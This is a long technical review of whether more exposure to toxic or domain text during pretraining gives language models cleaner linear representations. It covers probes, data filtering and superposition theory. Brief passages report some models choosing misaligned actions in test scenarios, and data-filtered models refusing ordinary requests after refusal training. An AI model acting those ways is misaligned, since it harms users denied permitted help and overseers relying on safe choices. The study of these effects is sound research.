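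The two tokens for Jews also suggest a less favorable explanation, that a model trained on these posts may have learned to associate the word itself with abuse. Papasavva and colleagues found that "Jews" was the fifth most common named entity on the board, and one of the topics they extracted for 2016 grouped "Jew" with several slurs. This association could help a probe classify comments collected from the internet, but it would also lead the probe to flag harmless mentions. The head probes are less prone to this problem because ToxiGen's labels are balanced within each group.

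### Asking the models directly

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise toxicity when prompted. They gave each model four worked examples, then asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a ToxiGen sentence was toxic. A sentence counted as toxic if its average human rating was above 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Accuracy rose consistently as the share of 4chan text increased. Longpre and colleagues had found a similar pattern in fine-tuned models.

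This result complements the probes because it covers all six mixtures and concerns information that the model can use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can't establish whether the model can use that information.

However, yes-or-no accuracy also depends on how readily a model answers "yes", and small models often lean heavily towards one answer in this kind of test. If the clean model answered "no" too often, training on 4chan might correct that tendency without improving the model's ability to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. Computing an AUC from the probability of "yes" would remove the effect of this tendency.

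### What else differs between the two models

Suppose that repeated runs confirmed the gap in probe accuracy. It still wouldn't follow that toxicity in the training text caused it.

Li and colleagues show probe results only for models trained with 0 and 25 percent toxic text. In the same set of models, steering worked best at 10 percent and less well beyond that. If probe accuracy also peaked at around 10 percent, it would be a promising guide to how much toxic text to include. If it kept rising to 25 percent, as prompted detection did, a developer who chose the model with the most accurate probes would choose the wrong one. Probing the four intermediate mixtures would settle this without any new training. It would also help make up for the small number of runs, since a steady trend across twelve models is hard to attribute to luck.

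The 4chan model was also trained on 28 percent more text in total, and a probe's accuracy can rise simply because the language model has trained for longer. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) probed training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, another open model, for whether a statement was true, and accuracy climbed steadily. By contrast, the accuracy of the probes that Reblitz-Richardson fitted to simple moral sentences levelled off early in training. But implicit hate is harder to recognise than the difference between "betrayed" and "greeted", so an extra 5.6 billion tokens of any kind might well have improved the probe's accuracy.

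Li and colleagues already have part of the necessary control. They compared checkpoints trained on the same total number of tokens, but tested these only on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which random guessing would score 25 percent. Accuracy was 31.2 percent with no 4chan text, rose to 32.8 percent when 4chan made up 20 percent of the data, and fell to 31.4 percent at 25 percent. They could run the head probes on the same checkpoints. Training one more model on 25.7 billion tokens of C4 alone would also be worthwhile, since a 4chan model with the same total is trained on less C4. If that model's probes also improved by 0.9 points, toxicity would explain none of the improvement.

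The design also raises the share and the amount of toxic text together, though the two could have different consequences for larger models. AI2 trained the released OLMo 1B on 3 trillion tokens, about 150 times as many as were used for the clean model here. If one token in a thousand of such a corpus were toxic, the model would still be trained on 3 billion toxic tokens, more than half the number of 4chan tokens in the 25 percent mixture. Long training on a filtered corpus may therefore be enough for a model to encode toxicity well if the amount is what matters, but it won't be if the share is. Keeping the 4chan text constant while varying the amount of C4 would distinguish the two.

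A harder problem is that 4chan also differs from C4 in genre, including its tone, slang, shorter posts and share of arguments about politics, race and religion. Probes can't separate ToxiGen's toxic and harmless sentences by detecting forum style, because both kinds come from the same generator and mention the same groups. But a model trained on millions of arguments about minorities may represent statements about minorities in more detail, whether or not those arguments were abusive. Its probes would then improve because of the topic of the training data.

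The dataset makes a good control possible because Papasavva and colleagues attached a Perspective score to every post that contains text. Researchers could train one model on C4 plus low-scoring posts and another on C4 plus the same number of tokens from high-scoring posts. The topics wouldn't match perfectly, but both sets would come from the same board and the same years. If toxicity is responsible, probes should work clearly better on the second model than on the first. If the two models improve equally, the cause is probably something else about the forum. Some coded abuse would slip into the low-scoring set, which would make the models more alike and understate the effect of toxicity. There may not be enough text for a 25 percent mixture, but a 10 percent mixture needs only about 2 billion tokens.

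None of these controls tests entanglement, which Li and colleagues measured only in their toy model. Yet after presenting the probe results, they conclude that the toy findings "generalize to Olmo-1B level models". The probe results show, at most, that more data on a concept goes with a better encoding of it in Olmo-1B too. It is still unknown whether the toxicity direction in the 4chan model has moved away from the directions of other features.

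Researchers could test whether toxicity is less entangled in the model trained with 4chan data, at least for a chosen set of features. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) describes a check in which each concept's probe is also tested on the other concepts' labels. If a probe has learned an independent representation, it should be accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on unrelated ones. Researchers could fit probes for toxicity, slang, negative sentiment, political topics and mentions of minorities in both of Li and colleagues' models. They would need test sentences in which these properties vary independently, because correlated labels would make the probes overlap. If the toxicity probe predicted the other labels less well in the 4chan model than in the clean one, that would be direct evidence for the claim about entanglement.

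The cosine similarities between the probes' weight vectors would be closer to the formal definition, but they are less reliable because a probe's weights can point away from the feature direction when features are correlated. Agreement between the two measures would be more convincing than either alone.

### Measurements in other models

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the head-probe comparison at any scale. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a later study of filtering text related to biological weapons, addresses the hypothesis when it discusses why filtering seems to give durable protection against unwanted scientific knowledge but not against toxicity. There is also evidence that frequency in the training data correlates with linear encoding for factual knowledge, notably in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo,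 2025).

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement for harmful text in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, about 30 times as much text as Li and colleagues used. They trained one group of models on only safe text. For the others, they added processed versions of harmful web text from the start of training, after 20 percent of it, or after 60 percent. To process the text, they rewrote harmful passages with an explanation of why they were harmful, and turned the worst of them into requests followed by refusals. For some models, they also inserted a special marker at random points in harmful passages.

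They then fitted linear probes to the last layer to separate safe from unsafe web text, using labels from GPT-4o-mini. The earlier the harmful material entered training, the better the probes separated the two classes. The improvement was slight without the markers and larger with them. The first and thirteenth layers showed similar trends, with less separation overall.

This experiment avoids two weaknesses of the 4chan comparison. Every model was trained on 600 billion tokens, so a longer training run can't explain the difference, and the harmful material derives from ordinary web pages rather than a single forum. Sam and colleagues report the spread over five training runs, but they don't say whether they repeated the pretraining or only refitted the probes. The models that were given the processed material earlier were also trained on more of it, so the result can't separate the effect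 of timing from that of amount, though this matters little for the question of whether exposure helps at all.

How the text was processed matters more. A model that learns to predict a marker for harmful text must distinguish harmful text from other text, so it is unsurprising that a probe can easily find the distinction. Rewritten passages that explain the harm may teach the same distinction less strongly. Li and colleagues' claim concerns raw toxic text without such markers, and the closest result in Sam and colleagues' experiment, which also used no markers, is their smallest. Sam and colleagues' probing labels cover harmful content in general, so a model could improve on this test by recognising dangerous instructions while encoding insults no better than before.

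## Exposure and linear representation in other concepts

If exposure makes concepts in general easier to separate, the effect should also appear outside toxicity. Factual knowledge is convenient for testing this because researchers can count how often the terms of a fact appear in a training corpus. One model also holds thousands of facts that differ enormously in frequency, so researchers can compare levels of exposure without training a new model for each.

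### Facts as linear maps

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Miles Davis", "plays the instrument" and "trumpet". As a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", it computes an activation *s* for the last token of the name in some middle layer. It later computes an activation *o* in the final layer, from which it predicts "trumpet". The computation between the two, *F*, is highly non-linear. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether a single linear map could nevertheless approximate it for every musician. They call this map a linear relational embedding:

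LRE(*s*) = β*Ws* + *b*.

To find *W*, they computed the Jacobian *J*ᵢ for each of eight example musicians. *J*ᵢ is the matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes in *s* change *o*. *W* is the average of the eight matrices, and *b* is the average of *F*(*s*ᵢ) − *J*ᵢ*s*ᵢ. This *W* underestimated the changes in *o*, so they multiplied it by a constant, β.

They scored each map in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same next token. Causality tests whether the map can be used to control the model. Suppose the aim is to change the prediction for Miles Davis from "trumpet" to "guitar". Hernandez and colleagues took the final-layer activation *o*′ that the model computes for a guitarist such as Cat Stevens, and replaced *s* with

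*s* + *W*⁻¹(*o*′ − *o*).

If the map is exact and β is 1, the map sends this edited activation to *o*′. In practice, they used an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions of *W*. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction, and the causality score is the share of edits that succeed.

The map was faithful for most subjects in 48 percent of the 47 relations tested. For some others, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive, the model reliably gave the right answer but no linear map reproduced it, so a model can state a fact correctly without encoding it linearly.

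Merullo and three co-authors looked for an explanation in the training data. They fitted these maps for 25 factual relations in OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, all of which have public training corpora. For the OLMo models, they searched about 2 trillion tokens and counted the training sequences that contained both a subject and its object. They repeated the measurements at eight checkpoints, the first after 41 billion tokens. Their main causality score appears to be a softer version of the original, since they report the stricter criterion separately as "hard causality".

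A relation's causality score correlated more strongly with its average number of co-occurrences (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Merullo and his co-authors call a relation nearly perfectly linear if its causality score is above 0.9. Average scores passed 0.9 at about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Larger models may need less exposure, but three models are too few to establish this. Some relations with fewer co-occurrences also had high scores, so frequent co-occurrence isn't strictly necessary.

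Stars and their constellations are the clearest example of facts that a model can recall without representing them linearly. After five worked examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84 percent of the time, but the relation's causality score was only 44 percent. On average, a star and its constellation appeared together just 21 times in the corpus.

### Is frequency the cause?

Merullo and his co-authors make no causal claim, because training models on altered corpora would have been too expensive. Relations that differ in frequency also differ in other ways. The relation between countries and their capitals, for example, involves more famous names than the relation between people and their mothers, and has far fewer possible answers. The correlation was weaker, at 0.42, for eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin. But co-occurrence is a poorer measure of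 exposure for these relations, because a text can explain what historians do without containing the phrase "researching history".

Predicting frequency from linearity gave mixed results. Merullo and his co-authors trained a regression model to predict how often a term had appeared in the corpus, using faithfulness, causality and related scores. Its estimate of an object's frequency was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70 percent of the time, roughly 30 percentage points better than a model that used only the language model's confidence and accuracy. But for co-occurrences, it barely improved on guessing the average. The link between frequency and linearity is strong across whole relations but much harder to detect for individual facts.

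Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tested the link in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, on 28 relations. Co-occurrence correlated with faithfulness at only 0.46, compared with 0.57 for the frequency of the object alone. These figures aren't directly comparable with Merullo's because they are rank correlations, use document-level counts, and concern faithfulness, which can be high for uninteresting reasons. When asked where someone studied, for instance, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map can often match it without encoding anything about the person.

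Rohweder and colleagues found a better predictor that doesn't use the relation. They gave the model the neutral prompt "[name] is known for", estimated a linear map from several names of the same type, and checked how highly this map ranked the answer to the real question. The resulting score had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. They conclude that linearity depends mostly on how prominent the answer already is in the subject's activation. This is compatible with an effect of frequency, since a country that appears alongside its capital in thousands of documents probably has an activation in which the capital is prominent. But their experiment doesn't test what causes the prominence.

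One of the paper's smaller tests removes many of the differences between relations by comparing countries within the same relation. It uses 22 countries for which the model correctly named both the capital and the largest city, nine from the original dataset and 13 that are rarer in text. The map reproduced the capital for 7 of the 9 original countries but only 5 of the 13 rarer ones, and the counts for the largest city were the same. An effect of frequency would produce this pattern, but with so few countries, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

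Direct evidence of cause requires changing the training data. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens, mixing in synthetic sentences that correctly compared, for example, the areas of two countries. When these sentences made up 0 or 0.01 percent of the data, the models never learned to compare areas and instead favoured a country for its position in the sentence. At 0.1 percent, they began to compare areas after about 2,500 training steps, and at 1 percent, within the first 1,000.

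So more exposure can cause a model to learn something it otherwise wouldn't, and there can be a threshold. But Chan and colleagues measured the models' answers, not the linearity of their activations. The added sentences also had exactly the same form as the test sentences, so they trained the models for the test much more directly than 4chan posts train a model to classify statements about minorities.

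### Why a fact is not like toxicity

A relation has many possible outputs, and a single matrix *W*, with millions of entries, must map each input to the right one, such as France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo. Toxicity, treated as a yes-or-no property, needs only one direction and a cut-off. A probe might easily distinguish trumpeters from other musicians even if no single linear map gave the right instrument for everyone. Frequency could therefore matter much more for relations than for binary properties.

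The causality score is also a stricter test than probe accuracy, because an edit succeeds only if it changes the model's output. Merullo's result is therefore better evidence of what models use than the toxicity probes are, though it is only a correlation.

The thresholds don't carry over directly either. If only one in 10,000 of the 20.1 billion tokens in Li and colleagues' clean training data were toxic, the data would still contain about 2 million toxic tokens, or 40,000 insults of 50 tokens each. That is far more than the 4,000 co-occurrences that OLMo-1B needed for a fact, yet probes on the clean model were less accurate than those on the model trained with 4chan text.

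A general property may need more exposure than a fact. Alternatively, the relevant counts may be for something narrower than toxicity. To recognise the accusation in the remark about counting the spoons, a model may need to have learned to associate a particular group with theft. The group and the stereotype are much like a subject and its object, and 4chan text could push many such pairs past a threshold. Researchers could test this by counting how often each group appears with each stereotype in the two corpora. If the idea is right, probes should improve most on the statements whose pairs became most common.

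### Models trained without medicine

The best evidence against a general effect of exposure comes from Rathi and Radford. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared three ways of filtering medical text identified by a classifier. Token removal replaces each medical token with a marker. Loss masking keeps medical tokens as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Document filtering discards whole documents classified as medical.

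Filtering removed much of the models' medical ability. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed less than 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 to match the one trained with document filtering. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

Linear probes could still detect medical text in the filtered models. Rathi and Radford fitted the probes to about 2 million tokens labeled medical or non-medical. Probes on filtered models were only marginally worse than those on the unfiltered baseline, and the gap closed as the models grew.

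The result was different for a finer distinction, between preprints about neurology and those about infectious disease. Probes on models trained with token filtering were substantially worse at telling the two fields apart, but document filtering caused no such loss. However, Rathi and Radford ran this test only on models with 61 million parameters, and at that size probes were also worse at separating medical from non-medical text. Larger models might do better on both.

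They also trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse consumer health questions while answering ordinary requests, and tested them on new examples of each.

| Filter | Telling two medical fields apart (61M models) | After refusal training (1.8B models) |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | Much worse than baseline | Refused medical questions at twice the baseline rate, with no notable rise for ordinary requests |
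| Loss masking | Much worse than baseline | Refused medical questions slightly less often than baseline and answered ordinary requests |
| Document filtering | About as good as baseline | Refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical questions |

Whether document filtering fails depends partly on the form of the refusal. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary requests. Token removal still gave a much higher refusal rate on medical questions than the baseline did.

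### Familiar and unfamiliar words

Rathi and Radford reconcile these results with the work on toxicity by arguing that a model without medical training only has to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones, whereas toxic text uses familiar words in a different way.

The first half of this explanation is plausible. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that word frequency affects the geometry of a model's token vectors throughout training. A probe might therefore detect unfamiliar words without using their meaning. This signal wouldn't distinguish neurology from infectious disease, because both would be unfamiliar, and the small models did in fact distinguish them poorly.

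The differences between the filters also fit this account. Token removal keeps the text that the classifier marked as medical out of the model's input. Loss masking leaves all of it in as context, so medical text should be less unfamiliar to the model, and the advantage in refusal training disappeared. Document filtering also leaves much medical text in. Only 23 percent of the original documents contained no medical tokens, and the filter discarded 18 percent, so at least seven in ten of the remaining documents contained some. That may have been enough exposure to make medicine familiar to the model, but not enough for it to learn the subject well. However, this account was fitted to the results afterwards, and nobody has yet used it to predict a new one.

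An explanation based on words alone cannot be complete. The classifier labels tokens by their context, so "virus" counts as medical in an article about infections but not in one about computer security. Rathi and Radford also wanted it to mark all of "insert the catheter", including the everyday words "insert" and "the". Some of the test questions were about symptoms such as dry lips and red eyes. To recognise these, a model has to detect unfamiliar combinations of familiar words, which is much closer to detecting toxic text. Dividing the medical questions by vocabulary would be a useful test. If unfamiliar words are responsible, token removal should help mainly with questions that contain words like "botulism".

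The probe labels also favour the filtered models. They came from the same labelling process that Rathi and Radford used to train the filter, so "medical" in the probe test means roughly "removed from training". A probe could do well by detecting what the filter removes, even if the model encoded little about medicine as a subject. Labels from an independent source, such as the library section a text belongs in, would make the test fairer.

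The second half of the explanation, that toxic text uses familiar words, is true of only some toxic text. The developers of C4, the clean corpus in the 4chan experiment, filtered it with a word list that *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) describes as a lexicon of sexual vocabulary. Some obscene words may therefore be rare in C4, while "idiot" and "stupid" are not. If Rathi and Radford are right, the model trained on C4 alone should already separate obscene comments from polite ones fairly well, and adding 4chan text should help most with hostility expressed in ordinary words. Li and colleagues could check this by running their head probes on both kinds of toxic sentence.

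An earlier result fits this prediction poorly. When Longpre and colleagues applied their strictest toxicity filter to the pretraining data, the score on ToxiGen fell by less than a point, even though ToxiGen's sentences consist almost entirely of ordinary words. However, they fine-tuned their models on labelled examples before testing them, which may have made up for the text removed from pretraining.

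Protein language models offer a comparison in which familiarity with individual tokens can't play much of a role, because their tokens are amino acids and viral proteins are built from the same small set as other proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without viral proteins, keeping the total number of training tokens fixed. They fitted linear probes to the models' attention weights to predict which distant parts of a protein touch each other.

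Removing viral proteins from training lowered the probes' precision on viral proteins by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters, 1.7 at 650 million and 2.8 at 3 billion. On other proteins, the 3-billion-parameter model's probes improved slightly. Exposure to a domain thus improved the linear encoding of structure within that domain, even though the training data included every token with or without viral proteins.

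This resembles the loss within medicine and suggests that scale may not repair such losses. But Maiwald and colleagues didn't test whether the filtered models could still distinguish viral proteins from other proteins, which would be closer to separating toxic from harmless text. If the explanation based on familiar words is right, the filtered models should do worse at this than Rathi and Radford's models did at detecting medicine.

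### Early exposure or more exposure

If exposure does help, its timing may matter as well as its amount. Sam and colleagues found that their probes separated safe from unsafe text better when processed harmful text entered pretraining earlier. Each probe was a logistic regression on the last token's activation, fitted to 500 safe and 500 unsafe examples. They measured AUC on a balanced test set, averaged it over five seeds, and reported it only in plots. The seeds probably refer to repeated fitting of the probes, since a single pretraining run took six or seven days on 32 H100 chips. The effect was larger when they added markers to the harmful text, with a 5 percent chance of a marker at each token position.

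In this experiment, models that were given the processed text later also got less of it. It was introduced at the start of training, with 600 billion tokens left, after 20 percent, with 480 billion left, or after 60 percent, with 240 billion left. If the share of processed text stayed constant from then on, the last model got only 40 percent as much of it as the first.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but point out that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of text. With ordinary sampling, the models given the text from 20 or 60 percent of the way through training were often the safest. This is a reasonable argument that timing affects behaviour, but it doesn't apply to the probes. Separation improved steadily with earlier exposure, as it would if only the amount mattered.

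Merullo's results suggest that for factual relations, the amount of exposure matters more than its timing. Relations whose terms had co-occurred often enough were already highly linear after 41 billion tokens, about 2 percent of training, and the same co-occurrence threshold held at later checkpoints. *Alignment Pretraining* provides evidence that late exposure can also be effective. Researchers added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Models that received these documents throughout training chose the misaligned action in 9 percent of test scenarios, compared with 45 percent without them. Adding the documents only in the last 10 percent of training achieved most of the benefit. However, the study measured the models' choices, which can change without a clearer linear encoding.

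A fairly simple change to Sam and colleagues' design would separate the effect of timing from that of amount. If the harmful text were introduced after 60 percent of training, making it 2.5 times as common would give the model the same total as one trained on it from the start. Equal probe scores would suggest that amount matters rather than timing. In that case, a developer could pretrain on filtered text and add toxic examples near the end, so testing different quantities would take much less compute.

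## Superposition and why a rare feature may share its direction

Language models often have a clearer linear encoding of subjects they have seen more of. Li and colleagues favour an explanation based on superposition, in which features overlap because space is limited, and rare features overlap most. They took the idea from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which studied networks small enough to read every feature's direction from the weights.

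### Five features in two dimensions

These networks are autoencoders, which compress an input and then try to reconstruct it. The input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* compresses the input into *m* numbers, and the transpose of the same matrix expands them again:

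*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

Column *i* of *W* is the direction of feature *i*, *b* is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimise

*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)².

The importance *I*ᵢ is a weight the researchers choose to represent how much a feature would help a real network with its task.

Without the ReLU, the network's best solution is to keep the *m* most important features at right angles and drop the rest. With the ReLU, the best solution depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense (active in most inputs), the network stored only the two most important ones. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

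Dropping a feature causes an error every time the feature occurs. Storing it in an overlapping direction causes interference instead, because an active feature *j* adds *x*ⱼ(*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ) to the reconstruction of feature *i*. If *j* is the only active feature and the overlap is negative, this pushes the reconstruction of *i* below zero, and the ReLU sets it back to zero, the correct value. A slightly negative constant in *b* removes small positive interference in the same way. Most of the remaining error comes from overlapping features that are active together, which seldom happens when features are sparse.

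### The price of sharing

The smallest case is two features in one dimension. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work it out for features of equal frequency in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, and their calculation extends easily to unequal frequencies. Suppose slang is present in a text with probability *p* and toxicity with a lower probability *q*, and that the two are independent and equally important. Each feature has the value 1 when present and 0 when absent.

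The network could store only slang, which would give an error of 1 on every toxic text and an average error of *q*. Or it could store slang as +1 and toxicity as −1 in *h*, so that a positive *h* means slang and a negative *h* means toxicity. This fails only when a text contains both, because they cancel and the network misses both. Averaged over all texts, the error is 2*pq*.

If 10 percent of texts contain slang and 1 percent are toxic, dropping toxicity gives a loss of 0.01 and sharing a direction gives a loss of 0.002. Sharing gives the lower loss whenever *p*, the frequency of slang, is below one half, whatever the value of *q*, the frequency of toxicity. So in this case, whether toxicity shares a direction depends on how common slang is and how much each feature matters for the network's task, not on how rare toxicity is. If toxicity matters much less than slang, dropping it becomes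 the better choice.

Rarity matters once there is a choice about which features share an axis. We now add a second dimension and a third independent feature, French, which is present in 5 percent of texts. One feature can have its own axis while the other two point in opposite directions along the second axis, or all three can be spread 120 degrees apart. The table gives the average loss for each arrangement.

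| Arrangement | Toxicity in 1% of texts | Toxicity in 20% of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Slang has its own axis | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| French has its own axis | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| Toxicity has its own axis | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| All three at 120 degrees | 0.003 | 0.019 |

When toxicity is rare, the arrangement with the lowest total loss, of the four, gives slang its own axis and has toxicity share one with French. When toxicity is the most common of the three features, it gets its own axis in the best arrangement, slang shares with French, and the total loss is ten times as high. If all three features were equally common, and present in less than a third of texts, the even spread would have the lowest loss.

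At a frequency of 1 percent, toxicity shares a direction with French rather than slang, because sharing causes the least error when it is between the two rarest features. French is more common than toxicity but rarer than every other feature.

Elhage and colleagues observed a smoother version of this in trained networks. They started from the pentagon, with each of its five features active 5 percent of the time, and changed the frequency of one. The other four directions moved away from that feature's direction as it became more common and toward it as it became rarer. Once the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four as two opposite pairs. A very rare feature may therefore have no direction to steer.

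The pattern also holds with many more features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained similar autoencoders to represent 1,000 features in 10 to 100 dimensions. The features' frequencies fell off steeply, roughly as word frequencies do. Rarer features had shorter vectors and overlapped more on average than the most frequent features, whose overlap was close to the geometric minimum.

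The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls rare features natural candidates for superposition and adds that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions. But in pretraining, a feature gets a clean direction by helping to predict text. The loss doesn't depend on whether developers will later want to control the feature, so being a safety concern doesn't give toxicity a cleaner direction.

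### Entanglement and its lower limit

Training does not minimise the entanglement *E*ᵢ of a feature, which is its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature. Two opposite vectors have the maximum entanglement of 1, even though an autoencoder can store sparse features as opposites with very little loss. Entanglement is a better guide to what happens when someone edits the activations. If toxicity and French have opposite directions, subtracting toxicity from a harmless English sentence makes the network reconstruct French that isn't there.

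Some entanglement is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions. The Welch bound, which L. R. Welch published in 1974, gives a minimum for the largest overlap between any two of *N* unit vectors *v*ᵢ in *M* dimensions. It follows from the matrix *G* whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is *v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ.

1. Each diagonal entry of *G* is 1, so the diagonal adds up to *N*. The eigenvalues of *G* also add up to *N*.
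2. Because the vectors lie in *M* dimensions, at most *M* eigenvalues differ from zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when they all equal *N*/*M*, so it is at least *N*²/*M*.
3. That sum equals the sum of all the squared entries of *G*. Taking away the *N* ones on the diagonal leaves at least *N*²/*M* − *N* = *N*(*N* − *M*)/*M* for the squared overlaps between different vectors.
4. There are *N*(*N* − 1) such entries, so their average is at least (*N* − *M*)/((*N* − 1)*M*). The largest can't be smaller than the average.

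Taking the square root gives

max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| ≥ √((*N* − *M*)/((*N* − 1)*M*)).

For three vectors in a plane, this lower bound is √(1/4) = 0.5, which evenly spread vectors achieve. For the 12 features and 4 dimensions in the toy experiment of Li and colleagues, it is √(8/44), or about 0.43. Since the squared overlaps of feature *i* with the others add up to at most (*N* − 1)*E*ᵢ², the same sum implies that the root mean square of the twelve entanglements is also at least 0.43.

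Twelve vectors in four dimensions can't quite reach that limit, because all the overlaps would have to be equal. Liu and colleagues note that this is possible only if *N* is no greater than *M*(*M* + 1)/2, which is 10 in four dimensions. *Biangular lines revisited* (2019) lists a set of twelve that comes close, made up of the four coordinate axes and the eight vectors ½(1, ±1, ±1, ±1). Any two of these have an overlap of 0 or 0.5, so a network that arranged its features this way could keep every entanglement down to 0.5.

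### Twelve sequences in four dimensions

The toy experiment tests whether a feature becomes less entangled as it becomes more frequent. Li and colleagues generated training data from three cyclic Markov chains, which step through the same four tokens in different orders. One chain might repeat A, B, C, D and another A, C, B, D. Each chain can produce four distinct sequences, presumably one for each starting token, and each of the twelve sequences counts as a feature.

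They trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with four layers and a residual stream only four numbers wide. One chain contributed less data than the other two, and they varied how much less. For each amount, they trained ten models with different random seeds. To find the feature directions, they fitted probes for each combination of feature and last token, then averaged the probes' weights over the tokens.

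The features of the under-sampled chain were the most entangled when their data was scarcest. As the data increased, their entanglement dropped sharply toward the other features' average of about 0.8, which Li and colleagues call the natural entanglement for fitting these features into four dimensions.

That level is surprisingly high, since twelve vectors in four dimensions can be arranged to have an entanglement of 0.5. Twelve random directions average about 0.84, so even the well-sampled features were hardly better separated than by chance. Extra data brought the rare features down to roughly that level but didn't give them clean directions of their own.

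One likely reason is that the twelve features never occur together, since each training sequence comes from one chain and has one starting point. When Elhage and colleagues trained autoencoders on mutually exclusive features, the networks placed them in opposite directions, which produces the maximum entanglement but adds almost no error. The transformer in the Markov-chain experiment likewise has to tell the sequences apart but never has to represent two at once, so training puts little pressure on it to keep their directions far from parallel.

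Another possible explanation for the extra entanglement of the rare features is that a model trained on few examples of one chain may not yet have learned to tell it from the others. It would then process "A, C, B" much as it processes sequences from a familiar chain, and probes for the two would point in similar directions. More data would reduce the overlap because the model had learned the chain, whether or not it was short of dimensions.

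Widening the residual stream would distinguish between the explanations. With twelve or more dimensions, every feature could have its own direction, so if the rare features were still more entangled than the rest, lack of room could not be the cause. Li and colleagues describe the interplay between the number of features and the size of the hidden space as under-explored. Shi and colleagues show that features can mix even when there is enough room. In some networks with ample width, one neuron responds to several features because the random starting weights assigned them to it and the training method didn't separate them.

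The experiment establishes a relationship between frequency and entanglement in a real, though tiny, transformer, and with ten seeds for each setting, the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment is much weaker evidence about why the relationship exists.

### Is toxicity rare, and is space short?

Li and colleagues compare toxicity in a filtered corpus such as C4 to the under-sampled chain, and hypothesise that more toxic text would likewise help the model represent toxicity. The analogy holds only if toxicity is rare compared with the other features competing for space and the model has seen too few examples of it.

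Toxicity in general may not be rare enough to share a direction. Liu and colleagues found that token frequencies in ordinary text follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, so the hundredth most common token is about a hundred times rarer than the most common. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the 900th most common would appear about once in every 10,000 tokens. If even that small a share of C4 is toxic, toxicity is far more common than most of the names, places and technical subjects that a language model represents. Particular kinds of toxic text, such as a coded slur or an unusual stereotype, could still be rare enough to share a direction.

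Estimates of the available space also suggest that the shortage is mild, at least for the model as a whole. In the autoencoders that Liu and colleagues trained, roughly *m*²/2 features could have nearly perpendicular directions. If the same rule applied to language models, one with activations of 1,024 numbers would have room for about 500,000 such features, and one with 2,048 would have room for 2 million. They also measured overlaps in four families of language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token's output vector as a feature direction. The average squared overlap was roughly 1/*m*, which gives a typical overlap of about 0.03 at a width of 1,024, far below the 0.8 in the Markov-chain experiment.

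These figures describe typical overlaps between tokens, but entanglement is a feature's largest overlap with anything, so they don't rule out a large overlap between toxicity and one other feature. The attention heads that Li and colleagues probed and steered are also much narrower than the model. By the same rule, a head with 64 numbers would have room for about 2,000 nearly perpendicular features, and one with 128 would have room for about 8,000. Features could well be crowded there, although each head presumably carries only some of the model's features.

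Overlap is also symmetric: toxicity can't overlap with French more than French overlaps with toxicity. Moving the two apart helps both of them, but in a crowded space French then moves towards something else. One way to keep track of this is the capacity of a feature, which Elhage and colleagues call its dimensionality. For unit vectors it is

*C*ᵢ = 1 / Σⱼ (*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ)²,

where the sum includes *j* = *i*. A feature with an axis to itself has a capacity of 1, and each member of an opposite pair has ½. The capacities of all the features can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. In the example with two dimensions, toxicity rose from ½ to 1 as it became common, and slang fell from 1 to ½.

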